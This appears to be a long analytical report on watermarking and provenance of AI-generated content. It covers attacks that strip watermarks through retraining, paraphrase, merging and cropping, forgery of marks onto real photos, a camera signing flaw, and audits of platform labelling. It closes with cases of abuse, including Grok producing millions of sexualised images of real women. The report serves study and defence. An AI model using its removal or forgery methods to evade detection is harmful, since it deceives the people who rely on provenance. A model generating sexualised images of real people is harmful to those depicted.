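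Xu and colleagues tested distilled watermarks on two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They applied four watermarks separately to each model, then retrained the eight resulting models as users might. The retraining methods were further pretraining on general text, instruction tuning on example requests and answers, and preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. Users can retrain all the weights or use LoRA, which takes less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

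For each retrained model, Xu and colleagues report a p-value for its texts, which is the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high. Before retraining, the p-value was below one in a billion for all eight models. They call a watermark significant if the p-value is below 0.001, possible if it is between 0.001 and 0.05, and absent if it is higher. The table shows how many of the eight models fall into each category.

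| Retraining after release | Significant | Possible | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Further pretraining, all weights | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Further pretraining, LoRA | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction tuning, all weights | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Instruction tuning, LoRA | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Instruction and preference training, all weights | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Instruction and preference training, LoRA | 3 | 5 | 0 |

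A "possible" watermark is of little use for judging a single text. After instruction tuning of all the weights, three of the four Llama 2 watermarks had a p-value of 0.03. A university that treated a p-value of 0.03 as proof would wrongly accuse about 300 students if it screened 10,000 honest essays.

The same watermarks are much better at identifying a model from a large batch of its texts. A developer who suspects that a commercial service is secretly running its model can collect many answers and test them together. In that test, the p-values stayed below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ after instruction tuning of all the weights, but further pretraining of all the weights again removed every trace. Xu and colleagues also trained models to give a fixed reply to a secret trigger phrase, and this mark survived all the retraining they tried. But the reply appears only when someone types the trigger, so it cannot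 help a journalist who has received one suspicious text. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes another way to recognise a copied model, using a mark in the arrangement of its weights. Reading that mark requires the weights, which the victim of a fraud does not receive.

Quantization damages watermarks much less than retraining does. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found no visible difference in detection between models stored with 8 bits per weight and with 4. Quantization methods are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. The paper gives a similar explanation for pruning, which sets some weights to zero. Overall, it still concludes that current watermarks for open-weight models "lack durability".

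Merging a marked model with an unmarked one dilutes the mark. In the earlier coin-toss example, a marked passage of 200 tokens had a standard score of about 3.5. If merging halves the excess of 1s, that score drops to about 1.8, and the detector needs 800 tokens to get back to 3.5. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* found that edited weights kept their mark through merging better than distilled ones. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that developers can train a watermark in advance to withstand merging, and that earlier work had directly improved durability only against fine-tuning.

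The choice of test texts can also affect how well a mark appears to survive. *OpenStamp* (2026), which proposes another watermark for open-weight models, cites a 2025 finding that instruction tuning can leave a mark strong in general text but weaken it in answers to instructions. A test on news articles could therefore overstate how well the mark survives in a chatbot's replies. *OpenStamp* tests both kinds of retraining, including a deliberate attempt to erase the mark with about 60 million tokens of web text. That is roughly 0.003% of the two trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 2, so this sort of attack takes far less computing than building a model.

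Even a mark that nothing could remove would cover only models whose developers included it. Copies of earlier, unmarked weights would remain on people's computers.

### Removing a watermark from text

An attacker who uses a commercial service can't alter its weights, but can edit what it produces. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without significantly damaging the quality of the output. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

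1. The attacker can judge whether an altered output is still as good an answer to the original prompt.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough, and that lead within a reasonable time from the original to an essentially random choice among all the good answers.

The proof uses the fact that a detector with few false alarms can count only a small fraction of all good answers as marked. An attacker who moves at random from one good answer to another for long enough is therefore very likely to reach an unmarked one, even without knowing the key or the type of watermark. That answer need not mean the same as the original. For example, a student who wants to hand in a machine-written essay needs only an unmarked essay that would get the same grade.

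Zhang and colleagues also tried their attack on three text watermarks, using Llama 2. The average standard scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. All three ended below 1.645, the threshold at which a detector would flag 5% of unmarked texts, but where the average was 1.6 or 1.5, many individual texts could still have scored above it. GPT-4, an OpenAI model which they used as a judge, rated the altered texts slightly below the originals, with average ratings between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1. The attack also removed two image watermarks, including Stable Signature.

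Two years later, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested in *Sandcastles in the Storm* whether the assumptions hold in practice. They used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to generate 270 marked texts, such as news articles and stories, with three watermarks, KGW, SIR and Adaptive. They applied seven versions of the attack, from changing single words to rewriting the whole document, and allowed up to 1,000 steps. An attack succeeded if the final score fell below the average for unmarked texts plus two standard deviations.

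The attacks succeeded 26.1% of the time. Ten volunteers then compared a sample of the successfully altered texts with the originals, without knowing which was which, and judged that about 60% had got worse. Counting only attacks that preserved quality, the success rate was 10.5%. It varied considerably between watermarks:

| Watermark | Average success of the seven attacks | Average after human review | Best attack after human review |
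|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 10.3% | 4.5% | 18.1% |
| KGW | 24.3% | 10.2% | 22.7% |
| SIR | 43.8% | 16.7% | 48.6% |

An attacker would use the best method available, so the right-hand column is a better guide to the risk than the overall average. An attacker who could see a detector's live readings could stop when the score was lowest, which would raise average success before human review from 26.1% to 36.4%. This is another reason for companies to be careful about who can use their detectors.

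Harel-Canada and colleagues found problems with both assumptions. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77.4% on a standard measure of agreement with people (the F1 score), and mistakes accumulate over hundreds of edits. To test whether the edits led to a random good answer, the researchers had language models pick which of two originals an altered text came from. The models were right in all 4,555 tests, so the altered texts were still much closer to their originals than the proof allows. Some good answers may also be unreachable through small edits. The researchers point out that turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* would pass through muddled mixtures that no judge would accept.

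But a text can lose its watermark long before it becomes unrecognisable. The attacks removed a quarter of the watermarks, even though every altered text could still be traced to its original. The experiment therefore shows that the proof's guarantee doesn't apply to these attacks, but not that the watermarks are safe. It also tested only one family of attacks, with judges that newer models may surpass. Zhang and colleagues predicted that their assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved, and Harel-Canada and colleagues say that cheap reasoning models could make the attack viable.

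### A limit for hidden codes, and a cropped picture

In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found a limit on watermarks that hide a string of symbols chosen with a secret key. The limit doesn't depend on an attacker's judgement of quality.

Suppose the string has 1,000 bits, and an attacker flips each bit with probability one half. Every bit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever it was before, so the string contains no information about the original. A detector can't distinguish it from the random string it would read from an unmarked picture. If the detector flags 5% of random strings, it will also flag 5% of these corrupted ones. No scheme of this type can be reliable once an attacker can change more than half the bits. With q possible symbols instead of two, the limit is 1 − 1/q, which is three quarters for four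 symbols. Francati and colleagues also constructed schemes that work for any amount of corruption below the limit, so the limit can't be any lower.

Cropping and resizing pictures, a routine edit, consistently erased a recent watermark for Stable Diffusion while leaving the pictures looking intact. The watermark stores its bits in the model's compressed version of the picture, and the edit changed about half of them. An editor can change every pixel of an image without changing what it shows. Other watermarks may survive this edit better, since a scheme that hides its bits elsewhere could lose fewer of them.

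Attackers have more powerful methods for pictures and sound. Young and colleagues cite research that removed watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality, including the winning entry in a 2024 competition for removing invisible image watermarks. Visible labels are even easier to remove, and novices can do it.

### When there is no need to remove anything

All these experiments start with marked output. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that their kind of attack makes sense only if the attacker's own model is much weaker than the marked one. Otherwise, the attacker could ignore the marked text and generate a fresh answer. A phishing email or a fake review only has to be convincing enough for the job, so the attacker's model doesn't have to match the best commercial service. Once a good enough unmarked model is available, a better watermark makes removal harder but doesn't stop attackers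 from using the unmarked model instead.

Removing marks still matters when only a marked service does the task well, when attackers don't know how to run a model on their own, or when they want to reuse a particular marked picture that someone else made.

When a picture has no mark, the journalist can use a detector that looks for traces typical of AI output. Young and colleagues describe such detectors as the main defence against attackers who use open-weight or custom-built models. They estimate that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on pictures and videos from known generators, provided nobody has tried to fool the detector. The journalist has 970 unmarked pictures, of which 270 are fake. A detector that was right 95% of the time about both real and fake pictures would flag about 257 of the fakes and 35 of the real ones, which would be far more useful than marks with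 a coverage of 0.1. But detectors on general sale do much worse, and Young and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberate attacks reduced detection of fakes to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%, a rate at which the detector would find only 81 of the 270 fakes.

### Marks copied onto other content

Attackers can also benefit from adding marks. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with a single marked picture and no key could transfer certain image watermarks to unrelated pictures, including real photographs. A company's detector would then wrongly attribute a real photograph to the company's AI. A politician could use this to dismiss an embarrassing photograph as fake.

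One defence is to use a digital signature as the watermark, so that the public can verify marks but not create them. Francati and colleagues describe such a scheme for text, which still works even if only a small section of the text remains unchanged.

That tolerance helps against removal but also allows misattribution. If a detector accepts a text because one paragraph is intact, an attacker can keep that paragraph and rewrite the rest. Ordinary robust watermarks have the same problem because they survive light edits, and an edit as light as inserting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A watermark may correctly show that Claude wrote most of a text, but it can't show that Claude wrote a particular quoted sentence.

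A content credential avoids this problem because its hash no longer matches after any change, but that includes harmless changes.

### Microsoft's study of combined marks

Young and colleagues linked watermarks to content credentials to try to get the advantages of both. Their scheme has three possible outcomes for the manifest, five for the watermark and five for the fingerprint. That would make 75 combinations, but some outcomes can't occur together, which leaves 60. The 20 high-confidence combinations all fall into two situations. In one, the file still has its manifest and the hash matches. In the other, someone has stripped the manifest, but the watermark leads the checker to a stored copy of it whose hash still matches the file.

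The watermark therefore restores full confidence only if the picture itself is unchanged. If a platform has also resized the picture, the watermark may still lead to the manifest, but the hashes no longer match and the checker can't be sure what else has changed. A fingerprint can't give high confidence either, since different pictures may have the same fingerprint.

Young and colleagues counted kinds of result, not how often each occurs, so 20 out of 60 does not mean that a third of files give a reliable answer. They also compared the likely benefits for 14 kinds of harm, including sexual images made without consent, phishing and disinformation. They expected each method to do little to reduce some of these harms.

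Much of the study concerns "reversal attacks", which make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. The photograph with one detail erased by an AI tool, described earlier, is an example. Some reversals don't require any change to the original. An attacker can have an AI system produce a close imitation of a real photograph, then publish a detector's correct verdict that the imitation is synthetic. People who don't compare the two pictures carefully may conclude that the original is fake.

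Another reversal uses the unsigned information, such as the date, that many cameras attach to a photograph. An attacker can change the date to make a picture of yesterday's flood look years old, and a checking site that displays the date will show the false one. California's AI Transparency Act requires large platforms to detect and display provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications. Young and colleagues warn that rules like this could spread such unsigned, easily edited data.

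They recommend that public checking sites show only high-confidence results, and that investigators get access to the weaker ones. This would protect the public from many reversals, but the journalist would get no answer for most of her files. In the flood example, a site that followed this advice would not show the date.

### Signing on a device that the attacker owns

A signature made on someone's own device is harder to trust than one from a data centre, because the device's owner may be the attacker. Young and colleagues explain that most operating systems let the owner replace or alter any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Special hardware can prevent the owner from copying the signing key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using the key on the device. An attacker can use such a program to get a genuine signature on a false statement.

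Phones are easier to secure than personal computers. Android and iOS protect programs from one another and from the phone's owner, and they can report cryptographically whether the expected signing program is running unmodified. Young and colleagues think that secure signing on personal computers would require a major redesign of most applications.

Signing everything online would avoid these problems but exclude people without a reliable connection, including some who film in dangerous places. Young and colleagues therefore want better protection inside cameras and phones. They warn that insecure signing on devices could damage the reputation of signatures made in data centres, because viewers may not distinguish between the two.

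### The Nikon Z6III

In 2025, a Nikon Z6III camera signed a picture it had not taken. Nikon had added content credentials to the Z6III in a firmware update on 27 August. Photographers could request a certificate through the company's cloud service and load it onto the camera.

By early September, the photographer Adam Horshack had found that a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode let him get a valid signature for a picture from another camera. He did not have to crack the cryptography, as Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

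Nikon then told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the email, which says that the credentials on existing pictures are "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their proof too, because a flawed camera's signature looked the same on real and forged pictures.

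Revocation did not immediately make the forged picture fail. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. The bigger problem was that the available checking tools, according to PetaPixel, did not check for revocation by default and still accepted Horshack's pictures. The pictures failed when he switched the check on. He asked the developers of one widely available tool to make the check automatic, and said that Nikon had done everything it could. A camera maker can revoke its certificates, but it cannot make other developers' software check for revocation.

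Locking the signing key in a protected chip would not by itself have prevented this attack, because the attack did not require stealing the key. The camera accepted a picture it had not taken, used it as material for one of its own, and signed the result. Young and colleagues note more generally that a secure signing system also has to protect what goes into it.

Nikon's service was still disabled a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). The company released another Z6III update in October 2026, but the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) do not include a fix for the signing function.

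Other camera makers are trying to verify what was in front of the lens. As Sony described it in December 2026, its *Camera Authenticity Solution* combines signatures with a check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. It covers still pictures but not video. A check like this would help an insurer if a claimant photographs a fake on a monitor, but not if the claimant photographs somebody else's dented car.

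## Audits: which generators mark their output and which platforms keep the marks

A mark gives no coverage if the generator never applied it or if the platform showing the picture ignores it. On a social network, coverage is the product of three shares: the share of synthetic files that come from a generator that marks them, the share of those that still have a readable mark when uploaded, and the share of those that the platform then labels. Auditors have measured the first and third by making pictures and videos with popular tools and posting them.

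### Fifty image generators in early 2025

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 image generators more than a year before the European Union's marking rules applied. They found 40 through Google searches and Apple's app store, much as a new user might, and ten on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. They made at least two pictures with each system, one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump at a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata and content credentials, ran the two watermark detectors they could find, and read each provider's documentation. They counted a system as marking its output if they detected a mark or the provider said it used one.

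Nineteen of the 50 systems met this test.

| Type of system | Tested | With a machine-readable mark | Of these, marked only some pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own model in its own app | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Apps that pass requests to another company's model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Apps that do not say whose model they use | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 5 |

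The share falls to 28% if the five systems that marked only some of their pictures are excluded. Twelve of the 19 used metadata and eight used a watermark (Gemini used both). Nine systems added a visible label, and five of those let the user remove it, for example by paying for a subscription.

Whether Stable Diffusion's output was watermarked depended on who ran the model. Stability AI's website, DreamStudio, added an invisible watermark, but three versions of Stable Diffusion that visitors could try on Hugging Face did not. Black Forest Labs' demonstration of its open-weight model FLUX.1-dev did not add one either. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig had to save some pictures in ways that may have discarded metadata, but this would not have removed a watermark from the pixels. They may also have missed watermarks for which no public detector existed.

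The 38% is a share of systems, and each system counts once however many pictures it makes. The share of pictures that are marked could be much higher, because the companies with the best-known services were the ones that marked their output.

### What the large services mark in late 2026

On 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU's rules took effect, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues asked ten popular tools for a realistic picture and a realistic video of a person walking down a street (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Three tools could supply only one or the other, which left 17 files. The researchers checked each file for metadata, content credentials, OpenAI's marks and Google's SynthID watermark. They then posted all the files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and posted the videos on YouTube too. The last column of the table counts the posts that had an automatic AI label a day later.

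| Tool | Maker has signed the EU code | Machine-readable marks found | Posts labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Yes | Credential, SynthID | 7 of 7 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Credential; SynthID on the picture only | 4 of 7 |
| Meta AI | Yes | Unsigned metadata | 2 of 3 |
| Grok | No | Credential | 6 of 7 |
| CapCut | No | Credential | 5 of 7 |
| Adobe | No | Credential | 4 of 7 |
| Runway | No | Credential, SynthID | 2 of 3 |
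| HappyHorse | No | Unsigned metadata | 3 of 4 |
| Kling AI | No | Unsigned metadata | 1 of 7 |
| Luma | No | None | 2 of 7 |

Fifteen of the 17 files (88%) had a machine-readable mark. This figure isn't comparable with the 2025 audit's 38%, because the newer test left out the small apps and Hugging Face models that had lowered the earlier figure. Five of the ten services (OpenAI's, Google's, Adobe's, Runway's and xAI's) were in both audits, and all five already marked their pictures in the earlier one.

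The marks have improved, though. xAI, the maker of Grok, has replaced plain metadata with a signed credential. According to techyes, OpenAI added SynthID in 2026 to pictures from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, in addition to the credentials it already used. Runway's picture also had SynthID. Anyone can ask Gemini to check a file for SynthID, and in this test it found the watermark in pictures from all three companies. A shared watermark therefore lets journalists consult fewer detectors. But the only mark outsiders could read in OpenAI's video was a credential, so a public checker finds nothing once a platform removes it.

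Other companies have been slower to let the public check their marks. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication about online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies with popular generators, including Midjourney, the voice company ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of the 13 appeared to have no public detector of their own. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every picture from its own generator.

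Text is harder still for an outsider to check. Anthropic marks the text of every Claude model released since 2 August 2026, and users cannot turn the watermark off. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, providers had until 2 December to bring older models into line with the EU's rules. Google has marked text from the consumer version of Gemini since 2024. But *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that no public tool can test for either company's text watermark. A member of the public with a suspicious letter therefore cannot use these watermarks to check it, even if the two companies mark everything their models write. The fact-checkers and other organisations with access to Anthropic's private detector can check for Anthropic's watermark.

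Nemecek and colleagues tested the published version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models instead. For computer code, detection was close to chance.

It is much less clear how many current open-weight models mark their output. Neither the Indicator census nor the September upload test examined a model running on a user's own computer, so the 2025 results from Hugging Face remain the nearest measurement for pictures. Voice is less well documented because the upload test left out sound and the census established which companies offered detectors, which is little help in estimating how many cloned voices are marked. When someone who wants to deceive runs an open-weight model, it seems safest to assume that almost none of the output is marked, since that person can leave out any marking code.

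### Who has signed the European code

The European Union's code of practice on marking AI content has separate sections for companies that provide AI systems and for organisations that use them. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the providers' section in August 2026. There were 95 in September and 103 on 18 November, when the European Commission (2026) last updated its list. By then, 219 organisations had signed the users' section. Some had signed both, so the code had 266 signatories in total.

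These totals are a poor measure of coverage. The 103 providers include the airline Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and one of those five may generate more content than all the smaller signatories combined. Some developers of open-weight models have signed, including Black Forest Labs, Mistral and Meta.

Many large developers are not on the list, including xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, ElevenLabs, Adobe, Amazon, Runway and Luma. The list also omits the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot, several of which release open-weight models.

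A company that has not signed may still mark its output. Seven of the ten tools in the September test came from companies that had not signed, yet six of those seven added a machine-readable mark. Midjourney and Stability AI's DreamStudio both marked pictures in the 2025 audit. Neither audit has evidence on whether DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are best known for text models, mark their output.

Signing the code does not guarantee a strong mark either. Meta has signed it and sits on C2PA's steering committee, but the only mark the public tools could find in the picture from Meta AI was an unsigned metadata entry. Every file from Adobe, CapCut, Grok and Runway had a content credential, although none of their makers has signed the code.

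### Uploading marked files to see what happens

A platform can use a mark to label content for viewers, and it can leave the mark in the file so that others can check it. In October 2025, reporters for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it had a content credential, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was synthetic, in a description they had to click to open.

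A larger test that month had results similar to those for the single clip. Indicator published 516 posts with AI pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators, and TikTok recognised only videos from its own in-app tool.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports labelling rates of 67% for LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% for YouTube and about a third for TikTok. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 pictures, or 14%. Whether a file was labelled depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used for the upload.

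One cause was that companies recorded the same information in different places. Meta AI marked pictures as synthetic in a standard metadata field for news photographs, while OpenAI and Google used a content credential. IPTC, the standards body that maintains the metadata field, reports in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that Instagram recognised some of Meta's pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not check that field. A platform can therefore fail to label a marked file because it reads a different part of the file.

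By September 2026 the four platforms in the test by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues labelled 36 of 59 posts, or 61%. Instagram had changed most, labelling all five files from the three companies that Indicator had used in March. Five files is a small sample, but Instagram would have been very unlikely to catch them all if it still missed six in seven. TikTok now recognised Meta's picture but missed both of OpenAI's files, which had valid credentials. X recognised credentials from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway but missed those from Adobe and CapCut. The test used one new account per platform and a single day's uploads, so a few of these gaps may have been accidental.

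Two of the 36 labels went to Luma's files, which had no machine-readable mark. Instagram and YouTube must have used some other clue, such as the visible watermark or traces of AI generation. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026. Creators can remove a label based only on this system, but not one based on a more reliable signal. The platforms labelled 34 of the 52 posts whose files had a machine-readable mark, or 65%. The rate was 87% on Instagram, 67% on TikTok, 57% on YouTube and 47% on X.

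The researchers also downloaded their posts where they could and checked the files. Most of the original metadata and credentials were gone, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools detect were still readable. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the file as new metadata and a new credential. When someone downloads a labelled video from another platform and reposts it on a different one, the file usually has no credential, so the second platform can recognise it only from a watermark.

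Platforms have kept changing their rules since. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X was testing automatic detection and tagging in November. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Instagram and Facebook announced on 2 December that realistic AI pictures, video and sound must have a label, and that they would limit the reach of posts without one. Instagram's earlier rule for creators had not covered pictures. The new rule gives honest creators a reason to leave marks in place, but deceptive creators have a stronger reason to remove them because they stand to lose more of their audience.

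### Labels on posts that other people made

In upload tests, people post new files that they want the platform to detect. To find out what happens with ordinary posts, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues collected 10,722 of them from the four platforms in late August 2026. Three quarters came from searches for subjects such as war, police, storms and politicians, and the rest from searches for terms such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". The researchers then examined a random 500 by eye, with two or three people judging each post.

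Among the 400 posts on risky subjects, the audit found 43 deepfakes, defined as realistic synthetic content that could mislead a viewer, whatever its maker intended. Fourteen of them (33%) had a label. With so few cases, the rate for similar posts could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. Synthetic content from the AI-related searches had labels much more often, probably because a creator who writes "madewithai" under a video has little reason to hide that AI made it. An average over the two groups would have hidden this difference, as average coverage did for the adverts and frauds in the earlier example.

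The 33% may overstate what marks achieve. On Instagram and TikTok, creators had added about 40% of the labels themselves, so some of the 14 labelled deepfakes were probably voluntary disclosures. If the same proportion holds here, automatic labels reached about a fifth of these deepfakes. The researchers also called a post synthetic only if it showed clear visual signs. Five posts they had classed as real or uncertain turned out to have AI labels, and the platforms and the researchers will both have missed other convincing fakes that had no label.

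The figure for advertising is more extreme, but the evidence is weaker. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by Resemble AI, a company that sells AI detection. Its software flagged one in 11 Facebook and Instagram ad files from 509 brands, which implies a total of about 37,000 files. If the software wrongly flagged just 3% of the files made without AI, about 1,000 of the 3,379 flags would be mistakes, but the disclosure rate among the rest would still be below one in a thousand. The study measures how advertisers and Meta behave. It cannot give the share of files that generators marked, because an ad can lack a disclosure even when its file was marked.

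### A worked estimate of coverage

These results give a rough estimate of how likely one of the four platforms is to automatically label a synthetic picture or video because of its mark. The estimate multiplies the shares from each step, because each share applies only to the files that got through the step before.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator marks the file | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
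| The mark is still readable on upload | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| The platform labels the marked file | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Coverage | 9% | 31% | 77% |

In the first row, the low figure is the share of systems in the 2025 audit, the high figure is the share of files in the September 2026 test, and the middle figure is halfway between them. The figures for the second step are assumptions, because the audits do not show how often people post a file straight from the generator rather than a screenshot or a copy from another platform. The last step uses the September rates for X, for all four platforms together, and for Instagram.

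Neither end of the 9% to 77% range is likely, because all three steps would have to go badly to reach the low end or well to reach the high end. The first step matters most and is the easiest to get wrong, since both audits give every tool or file equal weight. If Gemini and ChatGPT made 80% of the realistic pictures online, the first share would be at least 0.8, regardless of how many small apps marked nothing. A first share of 0.8, with the middle values for the other two steps, would give coverage of 39%. The rate of automatic labels on risky deepfakes, about a fifth, is below the middle estimate but within the range.

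Viewers may also miss a label because some appear only after a click. In the larger collection of posts, 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's were visible without a click. Instagram labelled 87% of the marked test files. If 60% of those labels were also visible without a click, a person scrolling past would see a label on about half of the marked files.

A journalist who downloads a picture or video to examine it can usually check only the watermark, because platforms will usually have discarded the credential. Only four of the 17 test files had SynthID, so with the public tools she could expect to recognise about 24% of a similar mixture, or more if most of it came from Google and OpenAI. She would do better with the original file, which she can easily ask the sender for.

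The first two shares should both be lower for deceptive content. If deceivers use the same generators as everyone else but only a quarter leave the mark in place, coverage is 0.63 × 0.25 × 0.65, or 10%, the figure assumed for deceptive pictures in the earlier calculation. If only one in five deceivers uses a generator that marks its output, coverage drops to about 3%. Upload tests cannot be used to estimate either share, because the testers choose well-known tools and have no reason to remove the marks.

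## Case records: the tools found behind fraud, sexual deepfakes and influence campaigns

Researchers, hotlines, regulators and AI companies have traced the tools used in many cases of deception and abuse. Each group draws on different sources, and the tools they found differ by type of harm.

### Celebrity deepfakes from downloaded models

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 image models that creators had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a model-sharing site, by the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Almost all were meant to produce realistic pictures of a named person. The researchers also manually reviewed 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of these imitated identifiable people, 96% of them women.

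These figures do not show how many deepfakes exist or how many are sexual. A downloaded model may produce thousands of pictures or none. Creators tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai's rules forbade sexual depictions of real people, so creators had reason to avoid sexual tags.

Many creators reported needing as few as 20 pictures of a person to make a model, and tutorials advertised results in 15 minutes on a good home computer. Most users did not have to make a model at all, because someone else had already made one. One uploader had contributed 975 models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed only one. A few enthusiasts can therefore make it easier for a very large number of people to switch to non-participating generators.

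Hawkins and colleagues say that non-consensual pictures of real people are often harder to make with closed models because those services filter their output. This fits the earlier point that people may turn to downloaded models to avoid refusals rather than marks. The Oxford count cannot test this because it included no hosted services.

### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to get it removed, has better evidence on motive. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders who make this material with AI. The foundation's analysts have seen members of dark web forums warn each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use them. Offenders fear that a company's records could identify them. The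 foundation lists surveillance, data retention and traceability as their concerns, but not AI labels.

This judgement comes from watching forums, not from counting pictures by tool. The foundation assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated pictures and videos as criminal in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. These figures imply that still pictures fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600.

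The figure of 8,029 is a minimum, so offenders did not necessarily make fewer pictures. It is low partly because so much of this material arrives without provenance. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this. Metadata sometimes names the model and software, but offenders can strip it out. The analysts can no longer spot most synthetic pictures by eye, so they may have counted some as photographs. The total also depends on where analysts search and what the public reports, as the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains.

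Police investigators have to work out whether a picture shows a real child who needs rescuing, and synthetic pictures take up time they could spend on real victims. A reliable mark would let them sort pictures faster, if offenders used tools that applied one. Some offenders have also discussed using AI to alter faces and other recognisable features in pictures of real abuse. A participating generator would correctly mark such a picture as modified by AI, and a hurried investigator might then set aside evidence of a real crime.

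### Victims who already know the picture is fake

"Nudify" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. In a Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward, and investigators identified 11 boys who had helped to make the pictures or share them on WhatsApp and Telegram. Another victim, who was 14 when classmates did this to her, said the picture brought "the same shame and the same guilt" as a real one. The foundation has also heard from girls whose photographs blackmailers had altered. Both the girls and the blackmailers knew the pictures were fake, but the threat worked because the girls were terrified that their parents or friends would see them.

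A label might help a girl convince her parents that a sexual picture of her is fake, but it would not stop her classmates from sharing it, so she would still need someone to take it down. Children in the United Kingdom can report sexual pictures of themselves through a service called Report Remove, and 21% of those reports involve altered images.

Many nudify tools are apps or websites that need no installation, so their operators could add a mark to the images. But operators who sell fake nudes have little reason to make them easier to identify, and some users would pay for images that are harder to identify.

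### Grok, a large hosted service

At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking the site's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that this took nine days.

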